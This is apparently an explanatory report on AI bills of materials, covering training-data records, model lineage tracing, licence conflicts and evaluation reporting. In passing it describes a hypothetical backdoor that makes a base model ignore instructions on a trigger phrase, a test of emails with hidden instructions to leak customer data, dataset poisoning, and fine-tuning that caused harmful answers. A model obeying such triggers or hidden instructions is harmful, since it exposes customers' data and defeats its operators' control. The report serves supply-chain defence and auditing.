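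In the meantime, government contractors would have to keep an internal inventory of the software, models and datasets in their AI systems. They wouldn't have to share it, but it would need to be good enough to let them promptly work out whether a new vulnerability affects them. The payment card industry already has a similar rule for third-party software. The authors admit that this stage would rely on suppliers' assurances that their records exist and are adequate.

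The reason for doing both is that either could fail alone. An agreed list could become what the memo calls an "academic exercise" if no customers are waiting for it, while a legal requirement without an agreed list could lead to incompatible AIBOMs and turn the industry against the idea.

The history of SBOMs supports part of this argument. An agreed list of fields has existed since 2021, and the formats and tools have developed considerably since. But many SBOMs still lack some of the listed fields, and customers receive few SBOMs. Agreeing on the fields is probably necessary for AIBOMs, but it would not make suppliers fill them in accurately or give customers a reason to read the results.

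Procurement rules would also affect open-weight developers only indirectly. A government customer could require the customer-service company to keep an inventory, but the small team gave its model away and has no contract with either. If the team hadn't named its base model, the company could investigate the weights, record the base as unknown or choose another model. The team would have a reason to complete its AIBOM only if it cared about losing users like this company.

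## Can an AI bill of materials record training data usefully?

A scanner can find torch in a finished program because the library's files are still there. By contrast, each batch of training examples slightly changes a model's weights, and the finished weights contain no list of the examples. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) point out in *AIBoMGen* that users can rarely tell from a model what data its developer used.

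Memorised passages are a partial exception. If a model reproduces a long and unusual text word for word, its developer very probably trained on that text. But models don't memorise most of their training data, so a failure to reproduce a text proves little. An outsider can sometimes show that a developer used a dataset, but can hardly ever show that it didn't. Without a record made during training, the customer-service company therefore has to take the developer's word.

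### Descriptions, names and hashes

Suppose the small team trained on its own private shop chats and on a public collection called support-talk (both invented). It could record this at three levels of detail:

- **Narrative summary:** "English customer-service conversations from public and private sources."
- **Named datasets:** support-talk, version 1.2, and shop-chats, version 3.
- **File hashes:** the same names and versions, with a hash of every file that the team used.

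The difference matters once something goes wrong with support-talk.

| Problem | Narrative summary | Named datasets with versions | File hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker poisoned it | The company can't tell whether its model is affected | The company can check whether the team used the poisoned version | The company can also detect a file that the attacker swapped without changing the version number |
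| A court rules that some of its files are unlawful | The company has to ask the team | The company knows that the team used the collection, but not which files | Anyone with the disputed files can check whether the team used them unaltered |
| Its publisher withdraws it | The company may never connect the news with its model | The company can search its records for the name | Researchers can also recognise surviving copies after the download page has gone |

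Hashes are the most precise record but also the most fragile, because they change if the team removes duplicates or converts the files to another format. The team should therefore hash the files as downloaded and again just before training, and keep the script it ran in between. A single hash for the whole collection is less useful because it can't show whether the team used a particular file.

None of these records removes bad data from a model. They tell the company which models to investigate, replace or ask somebody to retrain.

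### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

In 2022, the German non-profit LAION released LAION-5B, a public dataset of more than five billion image links with captions. Vandendriessche and colleagues cite it as an example of poor oversight because Stanford University researchers found many images of child sexual abuse in it. LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023, when Stanford published the finding, and released a cleaned version in August 2024.

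Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, was the easiest model to trace because its model card named its training data. But the card for the early versions listed "LAION-2B (en)", the English-language part of LAION-5B, so a search for the exact name "LAION-5B" would have missed it unless the record also linked the part to the whole. Anyone tracing the thousands of fine-tunes of Stable Diffusion would have had to go through the base model. If a developer had disclosed only "images from the public web", nobody could have traced its model to LAION-5B from that description.

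A dataset's name also doesn't show whether a model was trained on the illegal images. LAION distributed links, so each developer had to download the images itself. By then some links had stopped working, and the developer may also have filtered the results. Recording hashes of the individual images would have helped more. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes of known abuse images, and a developer could compare its own list with theirs without anyone looking at the images. But it would have to hash the images before resizing them for training.

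### How the EU template compares with an AIBOM

The training summary that the AI Act requires has a different purpose from a bill of materials. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) is mainly meant to help people, especially copyright holders, exercise their legal rights. The summary is a narrative document that names some datasets.

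| | EU template | Dataset fields in the G7's AIBOM guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Mandatory for general-purpose models | Voluntary |
| Public datasets | Name and link for "large" ones, general description of the rest | A separate entry for each dataset |
| Exact files | No hashes | A hash for each dataset |
| Amount of data | One of three broad ranges for each type of data | Statistics for each dataset |
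| Licensed data | Whether there is any, and its type (text, images and so on) | The same fields as for other datasets |
| Scraped websites | The top 10% of domains by amount of content | No special rule |

A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type that the developer used. A laboratory that trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text could therefore leave a dataset of 300 billion tokens unnamed. This threshold is reasonable for a summary but poor for security, because an attacker may need to poison only a small dataset.

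For scraped websites, small and medium-sized companies may list the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The ranges for text are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. Two models in the middle range could therefore differ by a factor of thousands in the amount of text they were trained on.

The European Commission chose these limits partly to protect trade secrets. A developer doesn't have to disclose the proportions of its sources in the training data. It has to name a third party's private dataset only if the dataset's use is publicly known or the developer wants it to be. The developer must update the summary when it trains the model on significant new data, but it doesn't have to when an old dataset is withdrawn, which is when users would most need an update.

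An AIBOM can be more precise, but its format may still leave out a hash of the training data. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) extends CycloneDX for secure research environments, where scientists analyse data such as health records. The fields it adds include hashes of the model, the software container and the results, but the field for training data refers to the source datasets and their access conditions. An auditor with permission could follow the reference, but couldn't tell from that field whether the data had changed since.

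### How open-weight developers have filled in the template

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026) could find only four summaries and one similar document in January 2026, five months after the duty began. They scored each on up to 242 questions, weighted by importance, and graded it for transparency (whether the information is clear and complete) and usefulness (whether people can act on it).

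The best document was for Apertus, a family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative, and scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. Some of Microsoft's answers to the template's questions about whether it used public datasets or scraped data were irrelevant. In one, Microsoft stated only that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

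The same research group, AI Accountability Lab, had graded 64 of the 80 summaries listed in its *GPAI Training Transparency* by early December 2026. The group had found no summary for another 46 models that it thinks need one, including OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS and several of IBM's Granite models.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
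| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | NVIDIA | B | C+ |
| Gemma 4 | Google | C+ | C |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

The highest grades went mostly to small developers that are open about their data, so publishing weights doesn't by itself lead to a good summary. The grades measure how well a developer completed the template, not how much a customer learns. Bria, which reports using only licensed images, got an A for usefulness in the January study even though the template requires very little information about licensed data.

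The gaps are often in the details needed to trace a dataset. Google's summary for Gemma 4 lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images but names no datasets, according to *EU AI Act가 요구한 Gemini 3, Gemma 4의 학습 데이터 요약* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for PyTorch users. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that most developers mention Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version. Common Crawl publishes new versions regularly, so the name alone doesn't identify the pages. The group also found that developers rarely explain what they do when someone takes down a public dataset they have used.

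### A record made during training

AIBoMGen, which Vandendriessche and colleagues at Ghent University presented in January 2026, is a prototype that takes the record out of the developer's hands. The developer trains the model on a platform run by somebody else, and the platform writes the AIBOM:

1. The developer uploads a dataset, a model and the training settings. It can't upload its own code, which could falsify the record.
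2. The platform copies these files into an isolated software container and runs a fixed training program on them.
3. It records the settings, the software environment and the results.
4. It computes a hash of every input and output, including the dataset and the finished model.
5. It puts the hashes in an attestation, writes an AIBOM in CycloneDX format that refers to it, and signs both.

Anyone with the platform's public key can check that the AIBOM is genuine and unaltered, and anyone who also has a copy of the dataset can check that it is the one the platform used. The entry "Other training data: none" is normally an unsupported claim, but the AIBOM could give it some support because the platform has information on everything that went into that run.

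Making the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether training took 13 seconds or 231. But these tests varied the number of passes over the data, so they don't show how much longer making the record would take with a much larger dataset.

Vandendriessche and colleagues state that the platform reliably detects unauthorised changes to any file it records. They support this mainly by working through possible attacks and their defences, and report neither a number of tests nor a detection rate. In principle, the method works for files altered after they are recorded, because their hashes no longer match. It doesn't help if an attacker steals the signing key or breaks into the platform during training.

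The platform also accepts poisoned data in a valid format and signs an accurate record of it. It doesn't observe how the developer collected the data, or what went into a base model trained elsewhere. If the small team fine-tuned the laboratory's model on such a platform, the record would cover the shop chats but not the laboratory's data.

For now, the team couldn't do this, because the prototype supports only certain classification and regression tasks on images and tables. A laboratory would be even less likely to give up its own training code. The paper describes another system, AICert, which uses a security chip to tie the hashes of the data to the finished weights and already supports some fine-tuning. Such hardware could eventually let developers run more of their own code, but users would then have to trust the hardware.

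### Could Moonshot prove what it removed?

In October 2026, Moonshot announced that it had removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to make the open weights less useful to hackers. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed the data from both the training corpus and the task environments used to train the model. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

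It isn't clear which corpus this means. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which came out in July. If Moonshot filtered only the later training data, the model may still have learned about hacking from K3's original corpus. Outsiders can't check, because Moonshot released its method of collecting K3's datasets but not the datasets themselves (Neurohive, *Kimi K3 Review*).

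A narrative summary would only repeat the claim. A list of named datasets could show that Moonshot had left out a well-known collection of attack code, but not whether it had removed similar code from a general web crawl.

Moonshot could allow a proper check by publishing signed hashes of every file before and after filtering and letting an auditor inspect the files. The auditor could see what the filtering removed, and a platform like AIBoMGen could in principle confirm that training used only the filtered files. K3's original training would need the same checks.

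No record could prove that everything useful to hackers had been removed. Moonshot kept general coding material, and an explanation of how to fix a security flaw often shows how to exploit it too. An auditor could at most confirm that the company had applied its own definition of cyber-related data consistently.

### Objections to recording training data

The most serious objection is copyright. A developer that names its datasets gives rightsholders evidence to use against it in court. AI Accountability Lab found that none of the summaries it had seen by August mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training. Supporters of disclosure can reply that the EU summary is meant to help rightsholders, and that a developer has no legitimate interest in hiding an infringement. This is a good argument for mandatory disclosure, but voluntary AIBOMs will probably be least complete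 where the legal risk is greatest.

Developers also regard their choice of data as a trade secret. A supplier of ordinary software can share such information with its customers under a confidentiality agreement, but anyone can download open weights, so developers can't inform all their users without making the information public. As a compromise, they could answer specific questions. The European Commission already recommends that developers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped a particular website that isn't in the summary. Laboratories could similarly tell the customer-service company whether they had used a withdrawn dataset, without revealing the rest of the list.

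Hashes keep training data only partly secret. Nobody can reconstruct a large file from its hash, but a competitor can hash every public dataset and look for matches. Hashing small records also threatens privacy. If the team published a hash of each customer's phone number, anyone could hash every possible number and recover them all. To prevent this, the team could hash large files that contain many conversations, or mix a secret key into each hash and give the key only to auditors. Either method would make it harder for outsiders to look up a particular record.

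Scale is a weaker objection, at least for hashing. Ten trillion tokens of English text take up roughly 40 terabytes. A processor that hashes 500 megabytes a second would need about 22 hours, and a hundred of them would need about 13 minutes. Training on that much text takes far more computation. Small teams have completed the EU summary well, and *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues that well-funded laboratories should be able to do the same.

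It is much harder to describe what the data contains and why the developer chose it. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that disclosure rules won't make companies accountable while the practices and reasons behind their systems stay hidden. For example, a list of datasets wouldn't show that the small team had deleted every conversation in which a customer complained. The company wouldn't need that information to find a withdrawn dataset, but it would need it to know how the model would treat an angry customer.

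## Can an AI bill of materials trace fine-tuned and merged models?

Suppose the laboratory discovers a backdoor in its base model that makes the model ignore its instructions when it reads a certain phrase, and wants to warn everyone who has built on the model. Hugging Face's list of derivatives won't be enough because the base-model entry on a model card is optional and nobody verifies it, as Bin Adil and Aamir point out in *modelDNA* (2026).

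### How publishers declare a parent

Hugging Face turns a base-model entry into a tag that links the derivative to its parent and gives the type of derivative. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses data on 1.86 million models to draw family trees from these links.

The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 contains the base model and 146 derivatives over five generations. The base has 18 direct children, of which 13 are quantised copies and five are fine-tunes. Only two of the fine-tunes have descendants, so the other 128 models come from those two. If either publisher had left the entry blank, its branch would be missing from the tree.

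*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face specify a parent. Some of the others have no parent because their developers trained them from scratch, while others have a parent that is recorded elsewhere. The instructions to annotators in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) warn that the parent's name may be in the model card, the repository or the accompanying paper. A person can check all three, but a program that reads only the card's structured field will miss a name given in the repository or the paper.

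The configuration file often contains a parent's name too, because common training software records where it loaded the original model from. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, looked for both kinds of entry in 317,133 language models from January 2025. They found one for 93% of the models, but only about 45% had an entry that led to another model in the collection. Some of the remaining entries may name real models outside it. Others are useless or misleading:

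- The entry gives a temporary folder on the developer's computer, such as "/tmp/tmp9vq9eg_x".
- It gives an old or shortened name. Many models name "bert-base-uncased" as their parent, but that model's full name is now "google-bert/bert-base-uncased".
- The developer copied the configuration file from a related model and didn't update it.
- The model names itself as its parent.

Even a correct name is of little use if the parent's owner has since deleted the repository.

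An AIBOM for a merged model needs an entry for every parent. Ajibode and colleagues kept only the most downloaded parent of each merge to avoid counting the same model several times. This is reasonable for statistics, but an AIBOM that did the same would omit the less popular parents, including any that contained a backdoor.

They also found chains in which developers alternated between merging and fine-tuning for seven steps or more, and they want AIBOM standards to allow for "cyclic" lineage. I think recording the exact version of each parent would solve most of this problem. A repository can appear to be its own ancestor if its owner merges the current model with one of its descendants and uploads the result under the old name. The version numbers would show that the apparent loop is a chain.

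### Which links can a hash prove?

Suppose the laboratory's base model has the following family, in which shop-helper is the small team's fine-tune and all the names are invented:

```
base
├── polite-chat (fine-tune)
└── shop-helper (fine-tune)
    ├── returns-adapter (adapter)
    └── shop-merge (merge of shop-helper and polite-chat)
        └── shop-merge-4bit (quantised copy)
```

Searching for the base model's hash would miss all of these derivatives, but hashes can still prove some of the links if publishers also record how they made each model.

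| Link | Can a hash prove it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| From base to shop-helper | No | Nobody can repeat the training without the team's private data, and even with the data the result would rarely be identical |
| From shop-helper to returns-adapter | In part | A user can check that they have the right copy of shop-helper, but not that the developer trained the adapter on it |
| From shop-helper and polite-chat to shop-merge | Usually, with the recipe | Anyone can repeat the merge and compare the hashes |
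| From shop-merge to shop-merge-4bit | Usually, with the settings | Anyone can repeat the compression and compare the hashes |

Merging and quantising, unlike training, are normally fixed calculations, so someone with the same parent models, software version and settings should get the same file. If the method includes a random step, they also need the seed, the number that started the random sequence. Some quantisation methods use sample data, which the publisher would also have to share.

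An AIBOM could therefore make two of the links in this family provable with almost no effort. The links from the base to its fine-tunes are harder to prove, and every other model in the family depends on them.

### Comparing weights

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so an investigator can look for a model's parent by comparing weights. One common measure, cosine similarity, treats each model's weights as a vector (a long list of numbers) and calculates how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. The score is 1 for identical weights and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

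Bin Adil and Aamir's free tool, modelDNA, combines this measure with three others. It samples the same positions in each model, so it downloads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes for a seven-billion-parameter model. The scan takes about two minutes. A quantised copy of a Mistral model scored 0.998 against its original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

They tested the tool on 15 models whose makers had documented the parent. It picked the correct parent for all 13 models in the main test, and none of 107 wrong pairings reached the threshold for reporting a match. They had set aside the other two as known weak points. The tool found no match for one, whose developer had added layers. For the other, a heavily compressed copy, it ranked the true parent first but gave no verdict. The results are promising, but the sample is very small. Even with no errors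 in 107 pairings, the true rate of false matches could be almost 3%.

The tool can also estimate the recipe of a merge, because merged weights are roughly a weighted average of the parents' weights:

shop-merge ≈ a × shop-helper + b × polite-chat, where a + b = 1

The tool finds the values of a and b that best fit the sampled weights. For Monarch-7B, a real merge of three models, the publisher listed the proportions as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It still did not certify the model as a merge, partly because two of the parents were too similar to tell apart reliably. The tool also needs a list of candidate parents, and it gives misleading proportions if the actual parents aren't on the list.

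Comparing weights can't detect distillation, in which a developer trains a separate model to imitate another's answers. A developer can also disguise a copy by rearranging its weights. Even a match may not settle a dispute over a model's origin. In 2025, an anonymous group published evidence that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied it, and according to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party could rerun the analysis.

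### Predicting missing labels

In SemFin, a method by Ajibode and colleagues, a "fingerprint" is much simpler. It records which settings appear in a model's configuration file and which tags its publisher chose, and doesn't use the weights. A setting for the number of bits, for example, suggests a quantised copy. They trained a classifier on models with known labels, then used it to predict five missing fields, including the licence and how the developer derived the model.

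The classifier identified the method correctly for 83.2% of the 16,579 models held back for testing, and the licence for 74.2%. The method result is less impressive because about 68% of the models with a known method were fine-tunes, so always guessing "fine-tune" would also do fairly well. The known methods also came from keywords in the models' files, tags and names, rather than from people who had checked how each model was made.

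The researchers then predicted the method for 167,089 models that had none recorded and traced each chain from the original model to its last descendant. They call the sequence of methods in a chain, such as fine-tuning followed by quantisation, a lineage pattern, and count repeated steps of the same kind once. The declared records contained 76 patterns, while the completed records contained 155, 86 of them new.

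The 86 new patterns account for at most about 6% of the chains in the completed records, because ten common patterns that were already visible account for about 94%. The new patterns therefore don't show that more than half of all lineage is hidden. Some of them may not exist, because the classifier's mistakes can create unusual sequences. If each label is right 83% of the time and errors are independent, both labels in a two-step chain are right only 69% of the time.

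SemFin also can't find a missing parent, because it labels links that Ajibode and colleagues had already found in the declared records. The laboratory could use it to identify which of its known derivatives are quantised copies, but not to discover shop-helper if the small team had left out the parent's name.

### Licence conflicts along the chain

The customer-service company also needs to know a model's lineage to tell whether it may use the model commercially. A developer might fine-tune a model licensed for non-commercial use and publish the result under Apache 2.0, a licence the developer may have had no right to grant.

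Ajibode and colleagues found at least one incompatible step in 87 of 250 declared licence patterns (34.8%). After filling in the missing licences, they found at least one in 154 of 419 (36.8%). The most common problem was a change from a non-commercial licence to one that allows commercial use.

These figures are again shares of patterns, not of models. In the completed records, about 60% of chains had Apache 2.0 or MIT throughout and so had no conflict. The small rise also doesn't show that undocumented models have about as many conflicts as documented ones. The classifier learned from declared licences, so it would tend to reproduce the habits of the people who declared them.

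The most widely quoted figure on licence conflicts, 35.5%, comes from a different study, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025). They collected records of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models. They then searched GitHub for Python code that used any of 9,112 popular models and checked that the code ran the model rather than just mentioning it in a comment. This left 136,375 repositories. A program then compared the licences at each end of every link.

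| Rules for deciding what conflicts | Dataset to model | Model to software |
|---|---|---|
| Jewitt and colleagues' own | 17.5% | 35.5% |
| EU licensing tool | 12.1% | 3.2% |
| An earlier academic study | 1.4% | 1.1% |

The 35.5% figure depends heavily on the rules for what counts as a conflict. In 85% of the conflicts, software with a permissive licence used a model with an AI-specific licence, such as one that bans certain uses. The researchers' rules cover these licences, which the older rules weren't designed to do. But a project that publishes its own code under MIT and downloads the model only when it runs may not have relicensed the model. I read the 35.5% as the share of links where the software's licence doesn't reflect the model's restrictions, not the share that break the law.

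A follow-up paper, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. About 62% passed through at least one item with no declared licence. Among chains with a licence at every step, 37.5% lost a type of licence along the way. The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, used in 1,656 of the applications, has an Apache 2.0 label. Its card lists 21 training datasets, of which nine have no declared licence and three require derivatives to keep the same terms.

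The follow-up could include only models that declare their training data, 7.1% of those on Hugging Face. Nobody knows whether the rest are better or worse. For the company, this means an AIBOM should list the licences of the model, every parent model and every dataset. A program could then warn about conflicts, as existing tools do for ordinary software.

### Signing each step

Radanliev and colleagues warn that attackers can forge the component list in an unsigned AIBOM. Publishers can sign both AIBOMs and model files, but a signature shows only who signed the file and that nobody has altered it, not whether the model is safe or what the signer made it from.

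A signed statement of lineage would add the hash of each parent and the method. If every publisher in the example family signed one, the company could trace shop-merge-4bit like this:

1. The statement for shop-merge-4bit gives the hash of shop-merge.
2. The statement for shop-merge gives the hashes of shop-helper and polite-chat.
3. The statements for those two give the hash of the base.
4. The laboratory's own signature confirms that the base is genuine.

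When the laboratory announced the backdoor, it would publish the base model's hash, and the company's software could find the match automatically. This would work even if somebody had renamed or deleted one of the repositories, as long as the statements survived. One way to preserve them is an append-only log, a public record that people can add to but not alter. Radanliev and colleagues list such logs among the proposed defences against forgery.

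The chain of signed statements breaks wherever a publisher hasn't signed or has signed a false statement. Comparing the models' weights would expose some of the false statements, so signing and weight comparison work better together.

Adoption of model signing is still at an early stage. Hugging Face lets publishers sign the changes they upload, and the Open Source Security Foundation has released a tool for signing complete models, but both are optional. Nobody seems to have counted the signed models on Hugging Face. Signing an upload also doesn't verify its base-model entry, so these signatures don't yet form a chain from a derivative to its base.

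### How many derivatives could the laboratory find?

The laboratory could probably find a minority of its model's public derivatives from declared records. The best available figures are that 30% of all models name a parent and 45% of language models have an entry that leads to one. The share of derivatives that can be traced this way is somewhat higher, because both figures also count models that have no parent. If 30% of Granite's derivatives declared their parents, there would be about 340 undeclared derivatives in addition to the 146 known ones.

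Later generations are harder to find, because when one model lacks a usable entry, its descendants can't be traced either. If 45% of publishers at each step gave a usable entry, independently of one another, the laboratory would find 45% of the direct children, 20% of the grandchildren and 9% of the next generation. Laufer and colleagues also found that model cards tend to get shorter from parent to child, so the records may get worse as the chain gets longer.

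The laboratory could in principle find most public derivatives, including undeclared ones, by comparing weights. modelDNA identified the parent of 13 of its 15 test models. However, these models came from well-known families, and 15 is too few for a reliable rate. Checking all 2.9 million repositories on Hugging Face at two minutes each would take one computer 11 years, or a hundred computers about 40 days. The laboratory could greatly shorten this by first excluding models with a different number of layers.

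False matches would be a bigger problem at that scale. If the tool wrongly matched 1% of a million unrelated models, the laboratory would have 10,000 false leads. The laboratory would have to treat each match as a reason to contact the publisher, not as proof.

Neither method would find copies that companies have downloaded and built into products. But the customer-service company can scan its own copy in a couple of minutes, even if the small team never named the base model. This seems to me the most practical use of inference. It works only if the base model is in the tool's reference database, which had 37 models in July 2026. The company would then have to test whether the backdoor had survived the fine-tuning.

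It would be easier to record the parent when the team makes the fine-tune, because the training software has the parent's files open then and already saves the location it loaded them from. If it also saved their hash, the record would still identify the parent after someone emptied the temporary folder or renamed the repository.

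## Can an AI bill of materials report evaluations usefully?

Once the customer-service company knows which model it has, it needs to know how that model behaves, such as how often hidden instructions in an email can make it reveal another customer's details. The main AIBOM formats have fields for test results, but a company can rarely tell from those fields whether a result applies to its own product.

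### Evaluation fields in the formats

A test result in CycloneDX can include the type of metric, its value, the part of the test data it covers and a confidence interval. OWASP's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* illustrates these fields with Alibaba's Qwen-7B, which scored 58.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The only test setting in the entry is "5-shot", which is part of the metric's name and means that each prompt included five solved questions.

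The example also mistakenly gives a confidence interval of 94.28 to 95.72 for a score of 58.2, apparently because its author confused the 95% confidence level with the score. With the guide's margin of 0.72, the interval would be about 57.5 to 58.9. A program that checks only whether the fields contain numbers would accept the entry.

SPDX lets an author give a decision threshold for each metric. According to SPDX's *metricDecisionThreshold*, this is the cut-off used to compute the score, not a pass mark. Suppose a model flags an order as fraudulent when it estimates more than a 50% chance of fraud. With a 90% threshold, it would raise fewer false alarms but miss more fraud, so the score means little without the threshold. SPDX also has a field that rates safety risk from low to serious.

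The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's list covers known limitations, as both formats do, and also includes security metrics. However, an author can follow the guidance without stating who ran a test, which version they used or how they set it up.

### Should results go in the AIBOM or in a separate report?

An evaluation score is the result of running a particular test in a particular way, whereas a component such as Torch is part of the product whether or not anyone tests it.

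The best reason to include results anyway is that a list of components doesn't show how they behave together. In *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe designing a detailed AIBOM at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and trying it on the laboratory's own AI platform and on Meta's Llama 3.3 models. They found that many entries depended on unverifiable statements from publishers, and that even a complete AIBOM revealed little about security. They concluded that the record should contain evidence from tests, tied to the files tested.

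An AIBOM is also a practical place to report evaluations, because it already identifies the model and a program could use it to reject any model without a recent security test.

The main objection to including evaluation results in an AIBOM is that results and components change at different times. If a researcher publishes a new test next month, the supplier would have to reissue the AIBOM even though the product hasn't changed. The supplier also usually issues the AIBOM, and has little reason to add an outsider's bad result.

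A link to a separate report avoids most of these problems. The AIBOM would contain the model's hash and the report's address and hash, so that nobody could change the report unnoticed. The G7 guidance already has an element for links to outside documents. But the company should also be able to search public databases of results by the model's hash, as it searches for vulnerabilities in torch by identifier. Otherwise it would see only the reports that the supplier chose to link.

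### The same model with different scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the same model in two setups and at six levels of reasoning effort, four of which appear here:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
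| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations. An AIBOM entry that named only the test could truthfully report any score from 17.5% to 99.9%.

Both setups are valid. ARC Prize uses the standard one to compare models under the same conditions, and the adapted one to measure how well a model performs with the features its provider designed for it. It now reports both, clearly labelled. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% score in a sentence that doesn't name the setup.

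Readers can easily draw the wrong comparison from such figures. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on the official setup. The newer model scored 62.7% on that setup, an eightfold improvement. Comparing 7.8% with 99.9% gives a thirteenfold improvement, but part of that comes from the change of setup.

Open-weight models have the same problem. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Meta's LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 on MMLU in one report and 48.8 in another because the two used different software to run the test.

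The name of a test can also be ambiguous. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces GPT-5's 99.4% score on "MATH" to one part of a benchmark called MATH-500. Anyone who compared it with a score on another version of MATH would be comparing results on different questions.

### What an evaluation record needs

Suppose an outside laboratory tests the small team's model, shop-helper, by sending it 400 emails with hidden instructions to reveal customer data. A useful record would contain at least the following (all the values are invented):

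| Field | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Hash of the weights and of any adapter | Shows whether the company has the files that the laboratory tested |
| Test | Hidden-email test, version 2.1, all 400 emails | Prevents comparisons between different questions |
| Settings | System prompt, tools, filters, temperature, answer limit, software version | Lets the company repeat the test and compare the setup with its own |
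| Evaluator | An outside laboratory, paid by the small team | Shows who might benefit from a good result |
| Date | 3 November 2026 | Shows which later attacks the test can't have covered |
| Result | 12 of 400 attacks succeeded, as judged by two people | Gives the numbers behind the percentage and the method of marking |
| Raw outputs | Hash of the file with all 400 answers, available on request | Lets someone else mark the answers again |

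("Temperature" is a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary.)

The attack succeeded 3% of the time. Allowing for chance, the true rate on emails like these is probably between 2% and 5%. It could be much higher for an attacker who studies the product and adapts the emails to it.

Raw outputs are the hardest part to publish. They may reveal working attacks, and if the test emails become public, developers can train on them, which inflates later scores. The laboratory could publish only the file's hash and show the file to customers or auditors who need it. They could then use the hash to check that nobody had changed the answers since it was published.

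Nathanson and colleagues then designed a framework of 41 fields for security evidence. They recommend that publishers include their results and test datasets, but they make the test settings optional. I would give settings at least the same priority, because the ARC-AGI-3 results are hard to interpret without them.

### Do results carry over to derivatives?

A test result applies to the files that the evaluator ran, so it doesn't automatically cover a fine-tuned, merged or quantised version. An adapter can change nearly every answer while leaving the base model's file and hash unchanged, so the record needs the adapter's hash too.

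Nathanson and colleagues found in October 2025 that neither SPDX 3.0 nor CycloneDX 1.6 had dedicated fields for quantisation and adapters. OWASP's guide has since shown how to give each quantised file in a repository its own identifier, so a record can at least point to the right copy.

Fine-tuning can change safety results a great deal, even when the training data seems unrelated to the test. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples that contained security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original never did. A version fine-tuned on secure code showed no such change, so the effect depended on the content of the examples.

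The researchers chose flawed data on purpose, and the effect was weaker in the open-weight models they tested. Fine-tuning on the small team's shop chats would probably do less damage. But anyone who had relied on the original model's perfect score would have been badly wrong about the fine-tuned one.

Compression has less predictable effects. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability of Large Language Models*, tested 66 quantised versions of four models on four safety benchmarks. Quantising could make a model less safe, and no method was consistently the safest. A publisher therefore can't promise that a quantised copy is as safe as the original just because the publisher used a well-regarded method.

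*One Leak Away* found that fine-tuned models tend to inherit their base's weaknesses, so bad results seem to carry over better than good ones. If the laboratory's base model fails the hidden-email test, the company should suspect that shop-helper would fail too, but if it passes, the fine-tuning may have undone whatever made it pass.

Batzner and colleagues note that even an exact copy of a model's weights can behave differently when another provider hosts it or another version of the software runs it. The company's own prompts and filters add further differences.

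### Shared formats for evaluation results

Every Eval Ever, which the EvalEval Coalition of researchers launched in February 2026, is both a standard format for evaluation results and a public database of them. Each record covers one run and has four main parts:

- who ran the test, and whether they also developed the model;
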